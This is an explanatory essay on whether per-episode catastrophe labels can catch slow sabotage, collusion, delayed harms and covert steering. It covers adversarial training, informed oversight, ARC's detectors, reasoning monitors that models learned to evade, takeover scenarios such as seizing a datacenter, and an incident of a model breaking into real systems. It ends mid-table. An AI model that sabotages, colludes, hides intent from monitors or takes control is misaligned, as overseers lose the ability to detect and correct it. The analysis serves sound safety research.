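# Catastrophes that cannot be recognized from a single episode

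## What a catastrophe label is and which harms escape it

In AI safety research, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that people are unwilling to accept even one. This is a problem for machine learning, which mostly works by letting a system make mistakes and then correcting them. Some proposals try to have the AI system make these mistakes in invented situations, before it does any real work. A judge reads records of how the system behaves in those situations and marks the catastrophic ones, and training then steers the system away from the marked behavior.

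A catastrophe label works only if the judge can tell from one record that something catastrophic happened. That is easy if a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian at high speed. It is much harder with slow sabotage, which is deliberate damage done through many small acts that could each pass for an honest mistake. Collusion is hard to recognize for a similar reason. Several agents, or several copies of one agent, coordinate against the interests of the people they serve or deal with, and no single record has to look bad.

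### The 2016 model

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano formalized the plan in 2016 in a model he called "learning with catastrophes". In this model, an agent (the AI system) goes through a series of episodes, each a bounded run such as one task or conversation. Each episode produces a transcript τ, which records what the agent observed and did, and a reward r between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its actions by a rule, called its policy, and learns by changing the policy to increase the reward.

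All of that is standard reinforcement learning. Christiano added a judge (he called it an "oracle"), which may be a human, an AI system or a team of both. The judge gives each transcript a catastrophe label, a yes-or-no verdict on whether that one transcript is catastrophic. It can label any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that never took place, so training can begin before the agent has interacted with the real world.

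Once the agent acts for real, it can no longer consult the judge, because nobody has time to review each action in advance. If a real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent has failed, however much reward it has collected. Two numbers therefore measure a learning method's performance: the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if none occurs.

Christiano set two conditions for calling a transcript catastrophic. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Without the plausibility condition, anyone could make any agent fail by feeding it absurd inputs.

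He also assumed that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The learner then only has to do about as well as the best policy, within some reference class, that never makes a catastrophic decision.

This assumption limits what the label can mean. Suppose a judge went by outcomes alone and flagged every transcript in which a bridge collapses. In some possible environment the bridge collapses no matter what the agent does, so no policy would be safe in every environment and the assumption would be false. The judge therefore has to consider the agent's decision as well, and presumably whether the agent could have known that it would end badly. So even in theory, the model covers only disasters that an agent knowingly or recklessly causes.

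### Hardening and the adversary game

With unlimited calls to the judge, the rest is simple in principle. Christiano's procedure "hardens" any learning algorithm by running a loop before each real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If the judge marks one of them catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, which is worse than any ordinary episode can earn, and go back to step 1.
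3. If the judge marks none, let the agent begin the real episode.

The loop eventually ends if the agent is a competent learner. The number of corrections in step 2 is at most the time the agent needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But step 1 is an exponential search that no computer could finish for a realistic task.

The tractable version replaces that search with a game against a second learner, the adversary. They take turns, with the agent picking actions and the adversary playing the environment by picking what the agent observes. If the judge calls the resulting transcript catastrophic, it goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with +1. If the transcript is harmless, the adversary gets −1. Once the adversary has failed N times in a row, with N chosen by the designers, the agent moves on to a real episode.

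The hope is that an adversary this practised would have found any catastrophe the real world could provoke. This is weaker than the result for exhaustive search, because the adversary may not be good enough. Christiano himself thought the approach had serious problems and would not work alone.

Researchers call this adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried it on a language model that continues stories, and built a tool to help human adversaries find the model's failures. Ziegler explained the motive in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that a really intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, so it has to get things right every time, or very nearly.

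### Where the guarantee stops

In the best case, the search covers every environment and the agent passes. Let J(τ) = 1 if the judge would flag transcript τ, and 0 otherwise. The designers then know that J(τ) = 0 for the transcript the agent produces in any environment. If they repeat the procedure before each of T real episodes, they know that J(τ₁) = J(τ₂) = … = J(τ_T) = 0.

To conclude that no catastrophe will happen, they also need the premise that every catastrophe makes J equal to 1 on at least one transcript. A stronger adversary or a larger N doesn't support this premise, because both only help to find transcripts that the judge would flag.

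A further problem is that the procedure maximizes reward among the policies that the judge passes. If a harmful policy and a harmless one both pass, and the harmful one gets slightly more reward, training favours the harmful one.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later proposal developed with Christiano's guidance, replaces "not catastrophic" with "acceptable" and builds the premise into the definition. Acceptability must be defined so that people can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. This definition makes the requirement clear, but someone still has to find a test of single transcripts that meets it.

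Early experiments could avoid the issue by choosing convenient catastrophes. *Trial without Error* (2017) had a human block an agent's bad moves in Atari games, where the experimenters stipulated what counted as catastrophic. In Pong it was letting the paddle get too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. All the catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that the agent could avert them by changing course just beforehand. The human only had to see one coming and needed no skill at the game. That was a sensible place to start, but it leaves the further premise untested.

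### Three ways past the judge

A harm can escape the label because it happens after the episode has ended and the judge has read the transcript. Homework help is an everyday example. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* describes a trial in high school mathematics in which access to a plain version of GPT-4 raised students' grades on practice problems by 48%. After losing access, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it.

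A judge who read the practice sessions would have seen students solving more problems. But the students were using the model as a "crutch", and a judge who knew to look for that might have predicted the later loss. So a judge may be able to spot the cause of a delayed harm before the harm itself is visible. A second version of the tutor, with safeguards, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the loss.

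A harm can also escape the label because it is spread over many episodes, none of which is harmful enough to be labeled a catastrophe. If a judge flags only transcripts in which the system loses its owner more than a million dollars, a system that loses a thousand dollars in each of ten thousand episodes is never flagged, even though it loses ten million dollars in total.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a more everyday case, in which someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and avoids prohibited content. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider others.

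Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens, and the studies they cite have mixed results. One found that three weeks of repeated contact with a flattering AI affected people's advice seeking and their satisfaction with real-world social interactions. Another randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effect. Heavier users in that study fared worse, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot, so the study can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

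An episode is longer than a single reply. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) sorts emotional harms from AI into single-turn, multi-turn and long-term ones, and points out that a multi-turn harm may contain no single output that a reviewer could flag. If all the turns belong to one conversation, a judge who reads the whole transcript can still see the full pattern. The harm escapes a label on single episodes only when it runs across conversations.

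The remaining way of escape is faintness. The harmful act happens in full within one episode, but its signs are too weak for the judge to tell it from innocent behaviour. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some through an ordinary search page and others by chatting with one of five leading language models. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so a blind choice would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The results for three of their conditions were:

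| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | not compared here |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The participants were shopping, and nobody had asked them to look for steering. A trained reader of transcripts would surely catch more, though the experiment didn't measure how much more. The chatbots also sold about a third fewer sponsored books when they concealed the steering. If that holds more widely, a harm that has to stay hidden also has to be smaller in each episode, so it takes more episodes to become serious.

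A worse maths grade and a sponsored novel are not catastrophes, but they are useful cases because the stakes were low enough for people to run the experiments. The worrying cases combine several ways of escaping the label. For example, a coding agent might weaken one security check in every fifty tasks. The damage is spread over many episodes, each weak check looks like an ordinary mistake, and nothing happens until an intruder turns up months later.

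### Rare harms are a separate problem

Some harms are hard to find only because they are rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. Anthropic explained in September that the test instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

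Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing transcripts. Its first automated search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and a wider search of 481 million found no others. The four cases amount to about one transcript in 120 million. An automated reader can overlook even a break-in, but the evidence for the missed case was in a single transcript.

When catastrophes are rare, it helps to take more samples and choose them better. *Online Learning 2*, which develops an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, shows this for a learner that can try dangerous options in simulation before committing to one. The learner's goal is to keep regret low, where regret is how much worse its choice does than the best available option would have done, and catastrophic risk counts as a very large loss.

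The number of trials a learner needs grows very rapidly as its tolerance for risk shrinks if it draws situations at their natural frequency. Starting with a rough guess at where the dangers lie makes the number depend on how accurate the guess is instead, but according to the post, a good enough guess may be very difficult to find.

But the proof also assumes that the learner can see the risk in each trial. That assumption fails when the harm is delayed, spread out or faint, and collecting a million more samples doesn't help because the judge passes those transcripts too.

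### The question and five answers to it

Can verdicts on single episodes put a limit on harms that arrive late, build up over many episodes or look innocent in each one? And if they can't, what should replace them? There are five main views:

- A good enough judge can label any single episode, because every catastrophe goes back to decisions that a sufficiently capable judge would recognize; Christiano proposed a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training, with help from "informed oversight", which the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes as training a system to give its overseer a report along with each action.
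- Some harms exist only across episodes, because safety can be a hyperproperty (a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs) and not a trace property (a requirement that a system meets exactly when each run meets it separately).
- Continued training can correct spread-out harm, since harm that needs many episodes belongs to the low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts.
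- Each episode should get an amount of risk instead of a verdict, drawn from a risk budget that caps the total; Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do something close to this when they give every round a probability of avoiding catastrophe and try to keep the product of those probabilities high.
- Training should remove the incentive instead of detecting the harm, so that a system gains nothing from a plan that pays off only across many episodes.

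## The view that a good enough judge can label any single episode

An AI system causes a catastrophe through its actions, and each action happens in some episode. If the judge read the transcripts and saw nothing wrong, perhaps the judge was not good enough. A better judge might have seen why the agent weakened a security check, or what months of homework help would do to a student.

### A stronger judge

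In *Learning with catastrophes*, reposted in 2019, Christiano wrote that a human might be able to label transcripts from weak systems, but that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. He therefore wanted a more competent team as the judge, and for the same reason the team needs a solution to the informed oversight problem.

A judge can be smarter than a system and still lack information the system has about its own work. The usual example is plagiarism. Someone asks an AI for an original story and it copies one from an obscure book. The AI has information about the story's source, but a smarter judge who can't search every book doesn't.

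Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the action's true value U(y). Training pushes A towards whatever earns the highest B(y). This is what B wants if the estimate is "efficient" relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict which way B will be wrong:

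E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every action y open to A,

where E_A is the average given everything A knows. If A knows that a story is copied and B doesn't, the left side is larger than the right, and A gains by copying.

*Informed oversight* describes one attempted fix, which is to let B see A's thought processes as well as its action. B then has all the information A has, provided B understands A's mind well enough to interpret those thought processes.

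The judge also might not need to catch every forbidden action. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed making up for a low chance of detection with a large penalty. If a forbidden action gains the agent g and the judge notices it with probability p, any penalty above g/p gives the action a negative expected value. A judge who notices one case in a thousand needs a penalty more than a thousand times the gain, and no penalty is large enough if p is zero.

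Saunders assumed that the designers can specify a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the concealment, and that the agent understands the penalties correctly. The second assumption is hard to satisfy in reinforcement learning, because agents mostly learn about penalties by receiving them, and a penalty this unlikely may never occur in training.

The same gap between a small chance and no chance matters in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). The center (ARC) considers an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C looks at the action and outputs 1 if it seems catastrophic. ARC wants to estimate

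P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution D,

even when this probability is so small that nobody will ever find an x that triggers the detector.

This approach estimates the probability that a detector fires from the structure of the network instead of from samples. Suppose the detector fires only if an action is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, and researchers find that each of the 20 features responsible is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, researchers can calculate the probability as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without finding an example. At the time, ARC's methods hadn't beaten baselines that use importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples the cases likely to cause trouble and then corrects for the oversampling.

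Christiano's judge is more competent than the system, but ARC's default detector is a weaker AI that people trust. To make up for being weaker, the detector can have more time to think than M had, and it can question M about each part of the action and check the answers for inconsistencies. It can also run its own experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand.

ARC thinks a poor detector might be enough to tell a benign model from a deceptive one, meaning a model that behaves well in training so that it can do harm later. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive model takes them on purpose, and will occasionally mistime one and take it during training. If it does this once in a million runs and the detector catches one in a thousand of these actions, the detector fires once in a billion runs. That may still be vastly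 more often than it would fire for a benign model, so a good estimate of the probability that the detector fires would distinguish the two.

This fails if M can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never catch. M can then take only those, and its measured risk will be the same as a benign model's. ARC also worries that some harmless actions might set off the detector, much as doctored images fool image classifiers. If benign models trigger it this way more often than deceptive models trigger it by mistake, the estimate can't be used to distinguish them.

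Slow sabotage causes a more basic difficulty, because weakening a security check isn't complicated. Honest programmers do it by accident, so even a judge who spots every flaw still needs to know why it is there. Suppose an honest coding agent weakens a check in one task in a hundred, and a saboteur does so in three in a hundred. A detector that flagged every weak check would fire for both, at rates that differ by a factor of three instead of many millions. It would also fail ARC's other requirement, that designers can find a useful model that almost never triggers it.

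ARC plans to improve the detector by distinguishing actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that look benign because M carefully selected them to appear that way. It thinks this should be possible, and the method it has in mind is mechanistic anomaly detection. Roughly, researchers start with cases they trust and study which internal computations make the actions look fine. If a new action looks fine because of different computations, they treat it as suspect.

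ARC's standard illustration is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. If someone has tampered with the camera, the picture may be identical, but the explanation for it is different.

If a judge could identify the motive behind an action, that would be the strongest support for single-episode labels, because it doesn't depend on how large the harm is. A saboteur and an honest programmer might write the same line of code, but only the saboteur chose it because it would pass for a mistake. The judge could then recognize each act of sabotage from its own episode.

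So far, though, this is only a hope. ARC wrote in 2024 that it didn't know how to build a detector with the properties it wanted, and that it hadn't prioritized the question because it thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail. The test also looks for selection by the model, but training can also select for answers that look benign, by rewarding those that look good to raters. Even the trusted examples would then look benign partly because training selected for it, and an assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicions might show no anomaly.

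Informed oversight also doesn't help much with harms that the system has no information about. The GPT-4 tutor that left students worse at mathematics presumably held no hidden information about this harm for a judge to extract. The judge would have needed knowledge about learning that the tutor lacked. A more competent team may well have that knowledge, but it would come from studying students over time, not from the transcript of one practice session.

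### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

The bridge that collapses whatever the agent does is one form of a dilemma that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised in a comment on Christiano's repost. If the judge considers only outcomes, no policy is safe in every environment.

Shah saw two ways around the problem. The designers can limit what the environment can do, or the judge can take the agent's actions into account. He suspected that the second would mean asking whether the actions were knowably going to cause something bad. That sounded to him more like training "robust corrigibility" than never letting a catastrophe happen, which the post seemed to promise. A corrigible system is roughly one that helps people stay in control and lets them correct it.

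Another commenter, rmoehn, objected that Christiano had covered this by including a bad decision among his conditions. Shah replied that he knew, and was asking what would have to be true of a judge who could apply that condition in practice. They eventually agreed that the judge has to decide whether the agent can be held accountable, and that the post should have listed this as a requirement. As a practical reason for leniency, rmoehn also pointed out that an agent required to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing disasters and building defenses, and neglect its task.

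Judging decisions makes some of the earlier examples much easier. A judge doesn't have to wait for a delayed harm if the agent could already foresee it. And if the system that loses its owner a thousand dollars at a time is stealing the money, the judge can flag the first theft, because knowingly stealing a thousand dollars is wrong whatever the total.

But the judge now has to know what the agent knew. For example, Claude broke into real organizations' systems during security tests after being told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. Although the outcome is clear from the transcript, the right label for Claude's commands depends on what it knew. Its decision was much more defensible if it had good reason to believe the instructions than if it noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

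*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, goes further in this direction. Its standard of acceptable behaviour allows a system to make honest mistakes or to do nothing interesting. The standard might require corrigibility, or that the system never deceives anyone, or "myopia", which roughly means caring only about the task in front of it. These are mostly facts about what a system is trying to do. Christiano had also asked that the standard not make a hard training problem much harder, and allowing honest mistakes helps with that.

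Hubinger's proposal also "relaxes" the adversary's job. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an actual input on which the model misbehaves. A deceptive model could defeat this by misbehaving only on inputs the adversary can't produce. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary can't write that input down, but it can describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input.

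An overseer then estimates two things for each pseudo-input α: how likely the model is to meet a situation that fits α, and how likely it is to behave unacceptably if it does. Their product approximates the risk from that kind of situation,

P(α) × P(unacceptable | α),

and training penalizes the model when the product is high. The overseer is an amplified version of the model itself, with extra resources and, at least early on, humans in the loop. Since it is built from the model, it should know about any trigger the model knows about. This is an answer of sorts to informed oversight.

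It also means that a corrupted model would be overseeing itself. Hubinger suggests using an older version that people are confident in as the overseer. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, it can search back through saved versions for the point where the behaviour appeared and restart training from just before it. The overseer must still be well calibrated, so that when it gives a low probability of unacceptable behaviour, the real probability is low. And if the model is dangerous, there must be evidence that would convince the overseer of this and isn't too hard to find.

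A simple calculation in the same post shows how much rests on the judge. Suppose a model behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed but unknown probability, and every value of it is equally likely to begin with. If the model passes m training steps, the chance that it behaves unacceptably at least once in the next n steps is

n / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean steps in training, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand steps of real use and about 50% over a million. Hubinger then considered cases in which one unacceptable act does no lasting damage and disaster takes several, and found that the guarantee was significantly better.

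In this model, harm that takes many steps is easier to prevent than harm that takes one, because the model assumes that the judge would have seen every unacceptable act in training. If the judge can't recognize the individual acts of a slow saboteur, m clean verdicts are very little evidence of safety, however large m is. Hubinger's list of hard cases includes a system that predicts the overseer's verdicts and defects only when it expects to get away with it.

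Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, so whether a judge can read intent has become a practical question. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks. This caught cheating far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, which is encouraging for ARC's idea of a weaker judge. But when the researchers trained the model too hard against the monitor, it learned to cheat without revealing its intent in its reasoning.

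That result is especially worrying for Christiano's plan, because it feeds the judge's verdicts back into training. Written reasoning can leave things out even without such pressure. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which models used them. The share of those cases in which a model mentioned the hint was often below 20%.

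A judge can look inside the network instead of relying on what the model writes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an open-weight Llama model. When set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still didn't consider it good enough for a robust defense. If a saboteur acted in one episode in ten thousand, a judge with this error rate would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

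My guess would be wrong to treat these error rates as fixed, since probes and monitors may improve a great deal.

Labels on intent can't flag unintended harm, however good the judge is, because there is no bad intent to find.

### The step that even slow harm may need

People usually notice when something is going badly, and then they retrain the system or switch it off. To do enormous damage slowly, a system therefore has to stop them from responding before the damage is obvious. If it does this within one episode, the judge only has to recognize that one act.

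Buck Shlegeris made an influential version of this argument in 2022, in *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*. In his story, a powerful and useful AI still depends on humans. It secretly takes control of the computers it runs on, which lets it alter what the researchers see. They keep improving it for the next month, unaware that some of their information is fake, until it is strong enough to act openly.

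The story includes plenty of slow harm, but it comes after the decisive act. Shlegeris stresses that this act is relatively easy and zero-sum, meaning it produces nothing of value and only moves control from humans to the AI. Both features should help a judge. An AI doing honest work often produces a weak security check, but it seldom needs to secretly take over the computers it runs on.

Shlegeris was partly answering the common objection that, if people trust a judge to assess actions that could take over the world, they could also ask the AI for a few actions that would save the world and have the judge check those. He replies that he assumes only that the situation is precarious enough for people to lose much of their control through a few small changes, not that the AI can take over the world in a few actions. A judge who could never evaluate a plan to save the world might still recognize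 an action that takes control away from people.

A scenario in which nobody obviously steals anything is a harder test of this view. In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

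Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in a comment that this way of writing misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He thought the badly aligned systems would end up controlling or creating military power and dispossessing humanity. Christiano thought failure would come before robots could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways for things to go wrong than robots winning a clean war. Shulman accepted that tools other than robot armies could have the same result, but said "either way you get to AI controlling the means of coercive force".

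If Shulman is right, even the slow scenario ends in a seizure of control that any judge could recognize. But Shlegeris's theft of control comes at the start, when a label could still prevent what follows. Christiano replied that by the time robot armies are killing people, the chance to act has long gone. In the first part of his story, he expected AI systems to avoid killing people, and videos of what they were doing to look fine even after things had gone badly wrong. Seeing the problem at that point would mean engaging with facts too complicated for humans to understand.

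Shulman doubted that such a middle period would last. He argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI, they will use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they have lost the power to undo it, they will soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover would follow shortly, perhaps within about a year. But a short middle period doesn't help the judge if nobody noticed the step that began it.

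The two also disagreed about how visible the earlier steps would be. Christiano expected most plausible ways of corrupting sensors to pass through stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognize, so training would discourage them. He thought this would eventually break down, but quite late. Shulman countered by quoting an earlier piece in which Christiano had warned that even a human-level AI would have many plans that are extremely hard to detect, such as working with an outside attacker who tampers with the sensors.

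In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano described a path to catastrophe with no obvious theft. He compared handing work over to AI systems to hiring employees. If it goes badly, the employees may have taken over the machinery that people would have used to hire someone else, rather than embezzled a little money. Once people have delegated to a hundred billion such employees, they have no alternative workforce, and the employees are strong enough to stop people from changing course.

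Much of the loss of control here could come from people's own decisions. A company lets AI systems run its accounts because they do it well, then lets them handle purchasing, then lets them hire other AI systems. A judge who read the transcripts might find good work in all of them. The company would have to try reversing these decisions to find out that it couldn't, and it might never try.

Not every slow harm needs a recognizable step. The argument that one must appear works best for a system that deliberately pursues something people would stop if they saw it, and that can't succeed without one decisive act. The coding agent that weakens security checks doesn't fit, because the intruder who exploits them may be a stranger whose break-in appears in none of the agent's transcripts. A system that steals a thousand dollars at a time may never need to disable anything if nobody adds up the accounts.

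A careful system might also split the decisive act, such as taking control of its computers, across many episodes. It could ask for one reasonable-looking permission at a time until the permissions together gave it that control. Designers can guard against this by keeping the most dangerous powers behind a single request that no combination of smaller permissions can replace. Some episode then has to contain that request, and the judge knows to look for it. It is harder to see an equivalent safeguard for a company that gradually hands over its work, since there may be no one request that matters more than the rest.

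## The view that some harms exist only across episodes

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI assistant on a shared server, and it tells a patient that her appointment is at 10:40. Nothing is wrong if the time came from her own hospital's records, but if a memory fault on the server caused the assistant to take it from the other hospital's records, it has leaked someone's private data. The transcript is the same either way, so a judge who sees nothing else can't tell which happened.

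A smarter judge would do no better, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer. A second run would help, with the same question but different data in the other hospital's records. If the assistant then gives a different time, comparing the two runs reveals the leak.

On this view, some catastrophes are like the leak in that they exist only in how runs relate to each other, so labeling a single run cannot identify them.

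### Requirements on one run and on many

Clarkson and Schneider worked out the general theory for computer security in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They treat a system as the set of all runs it can produce and call the record of a run a trace. For an AI system, a trace is a transcript.

A trace property is a set P of allowed runs, and a system S satisfies it if every run of S is in P (S ⊆ P). One example is the rule that a program must never write to the network after reading a file. Anyone can check this one run at a time, and a single bad run shows that the system violates the property. Christiano's catastrophe label also defines a trace property, where P is the set of transcripts that the judge passes.

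A hyperproperty is a set H of allowed systems, and a system S satisfies it if S is in H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which allows exactly the systems whose runs all belong to P. Most hyperproperties don't have this form.

The standard example is noninterference, the rule that secrets must not affect public outputs. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) defines it as the requirement that users without clearance see the same outputs as they would if users with clearance had entered nothing. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) gives a small example of a violation. Two runs receive identical public inputs for three steps. One produces an output at every step, and the other produces nothing at the third. Either run alone could come from a system that ignores secrets, but no such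 system could produce both unless it acted at random.

Some requirements unrelated to secrecy also depend on more than one run. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) includes robustness, the guarantee that a disturbance won't push a system far from its expected course, because testing it means comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. Limits on averages are another example. If a service must keep its mean response time below one second over all its runs, whether a ten-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

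A system that satisfies a hyperproperty can stop satisfying it when some of the system's possible runs are removed. This can't happen with a trace property, because every remaining run was already allowed. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If someone removes the first two options, the system always prints the secret. Training that steers an agent away from flagged behaviour also removes runs, so in principle it could create a violation that wasn't there before.

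### How many runs prove a violation

A judge can sometimes identify a violation without seeing everything a system can do. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if, for every system that violates it, at most k of the system's runs are enough to prove the violation. Extending those runs or adding others must not be able to undo the violation. Ordinary safety rules are the case k = 1. Noninterference is 2-safety for deterministic systems.

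An example with larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which an attacker needs to reconstruct it. The rule that the system must never output all k shares is k-safety, because each share can come out in a different run. If the rule covers secrets with any number of shares, no single k is large enough. For mean response time, no finite set of slow runs, however large, can prove that the mean over all runs is too high, because enough fast runs would always bring it down again.

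Where slow theft falls on this scale depends on the least a thief can take at a time. If every theft is at least a thousand dollars, a cap of a million dollars on the total is 1,001-safety, because 1,001 runs are always enough to show that the thief exceeded it. If thefts can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of runs is always enough, and the judge has to look at more runs as the thefts get smaller.

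Whether a fixed number of runs is enough to prove a harm can depend on how people measure it. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, show this for limits on how much a program may leak. They consider deterministic programs, with all secrets equally likely, and three measures from information theory. Min-entropy leakage tracks an attacker's chance of guessing the secret on the first try. Guessing-entropy leakage is the average number of guesses the attacker saves, and Shannon leakage is the average reduction in the attacker's uncertainty.

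Their examples are a login check, which tells an attacker only whether one guess is right, and a program that prints the password. With four possible passwords, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Login check leaks | Printing the password leaks | Runs that suffice to prove a limit of 1 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Guessing entropy | 0.75 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.81 | 2 | no fixed number |

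For these programs, the min-entropy leakage is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs. A limit of one bit therefore allows two outputs, and three runs with three different outputs prove it broken. For a fixed limit of q bits the number is ⌊2^q⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Guessing entropy has a similar formula:

k = ⌊(⌊q⌋ + 1)² / (⌊q⌋ + 1 − q)⌋ + 1.

With q = 0 both formulas give 2, which is noninterference again.

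A limit on Shannon leakage isn't k-safety for any k. For example, the login check leaks 0.81 bits with four possible passwords but only about 0.01 with 1,024, because a wrong guess then rules out so little. A run with the right password and a run with a wrong one look the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to prove that the leak exceeds half a bit. More generally, adding enough runs that share an output always lowers the average leak. If designers cap the number of possible secrets, every limit becomes k-safety, but with k as large as that number, which Yasuoka and Terauchi consider unlikely to lead to a practical method.

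### Merging two safe systems

The case against single-episode labels doesn't depend on any of these examples. We call a system safe if J(τ) = 0 for every transcript τ it can produce, meaning the judge flags none of them.

Suppose we merge two safe systems, A and B, into one that can produce exactly the transcripts that either of them can. J is 0 on all of those transcripts, so the merged system is also safe.

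This result is a problem whenever merging two safe systems can produce an unsafe one. Suppose the code to a vault has two halves, each useless alone. System A sometimes reveals the first half but never the second, and system B sometimes reveals the second but never the first. The vault's owner can accept either system. The merged system can reveal the whole code over two separate episodes, but a judge who passes A and B has to pass it too. Labels on single transcripts therefore can't correctly separate systems that give away the whole code from systems that don't.

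The converse holds too. Krebs, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties*, note that a requirement can be checked one run at a time exactly when it still holds after removing runs from a system that meets it and after merging systems that meet it. These two conditions are enough because the judge can flag each run that would break the requirement if it were a system's only run. Any system whose runs all pass is then a merger of one-run systems that meet the requirement, so it meets the requirement.

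The merger may have to combine infinitely many systems, and *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020) defines merging broadly enough to allow this. In an example from Krebs and colleagues where this matters, a system has one run that stops after one step, one that stops after two, and so on forever. Each run, and any finite collection of runs, stops within some time limit, but no single limit covers the whole system.

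Someone who believes in better judges could fairly object that, in the vault example, A might reveal its half because it expects B to reveal the other. A judge who could see that intention would flag A, so A was never safe by that judge's standard. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it takes the contents of the transcripts as given, and a record that includes the agent's reasoning or internal activations is a different transcript. But there is no guilty intention to record if A reveals its half by accident or for a good reason, and the hospital leak doesn't involve an intention at all.

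### Two bidders

The merging proof deals with what a system can possibly do, not how often it does it. Frequency can also fail to help a judge, since a harmful system may do suspicious things no more often than a harmless system that could do each of them.

Two hypothetical AI agents bid every day for the same advertising slot. Each bids $100 on half of all days and $20 on the rest. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and if the bids are equal, the winner pays that amount. In an honest market, each agent tosses its own coin to decide its bid, while in a rigged market they share one coin and always bid opposite to each other.

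| | Both high | Exactly one high | Both low | Seller's average income per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
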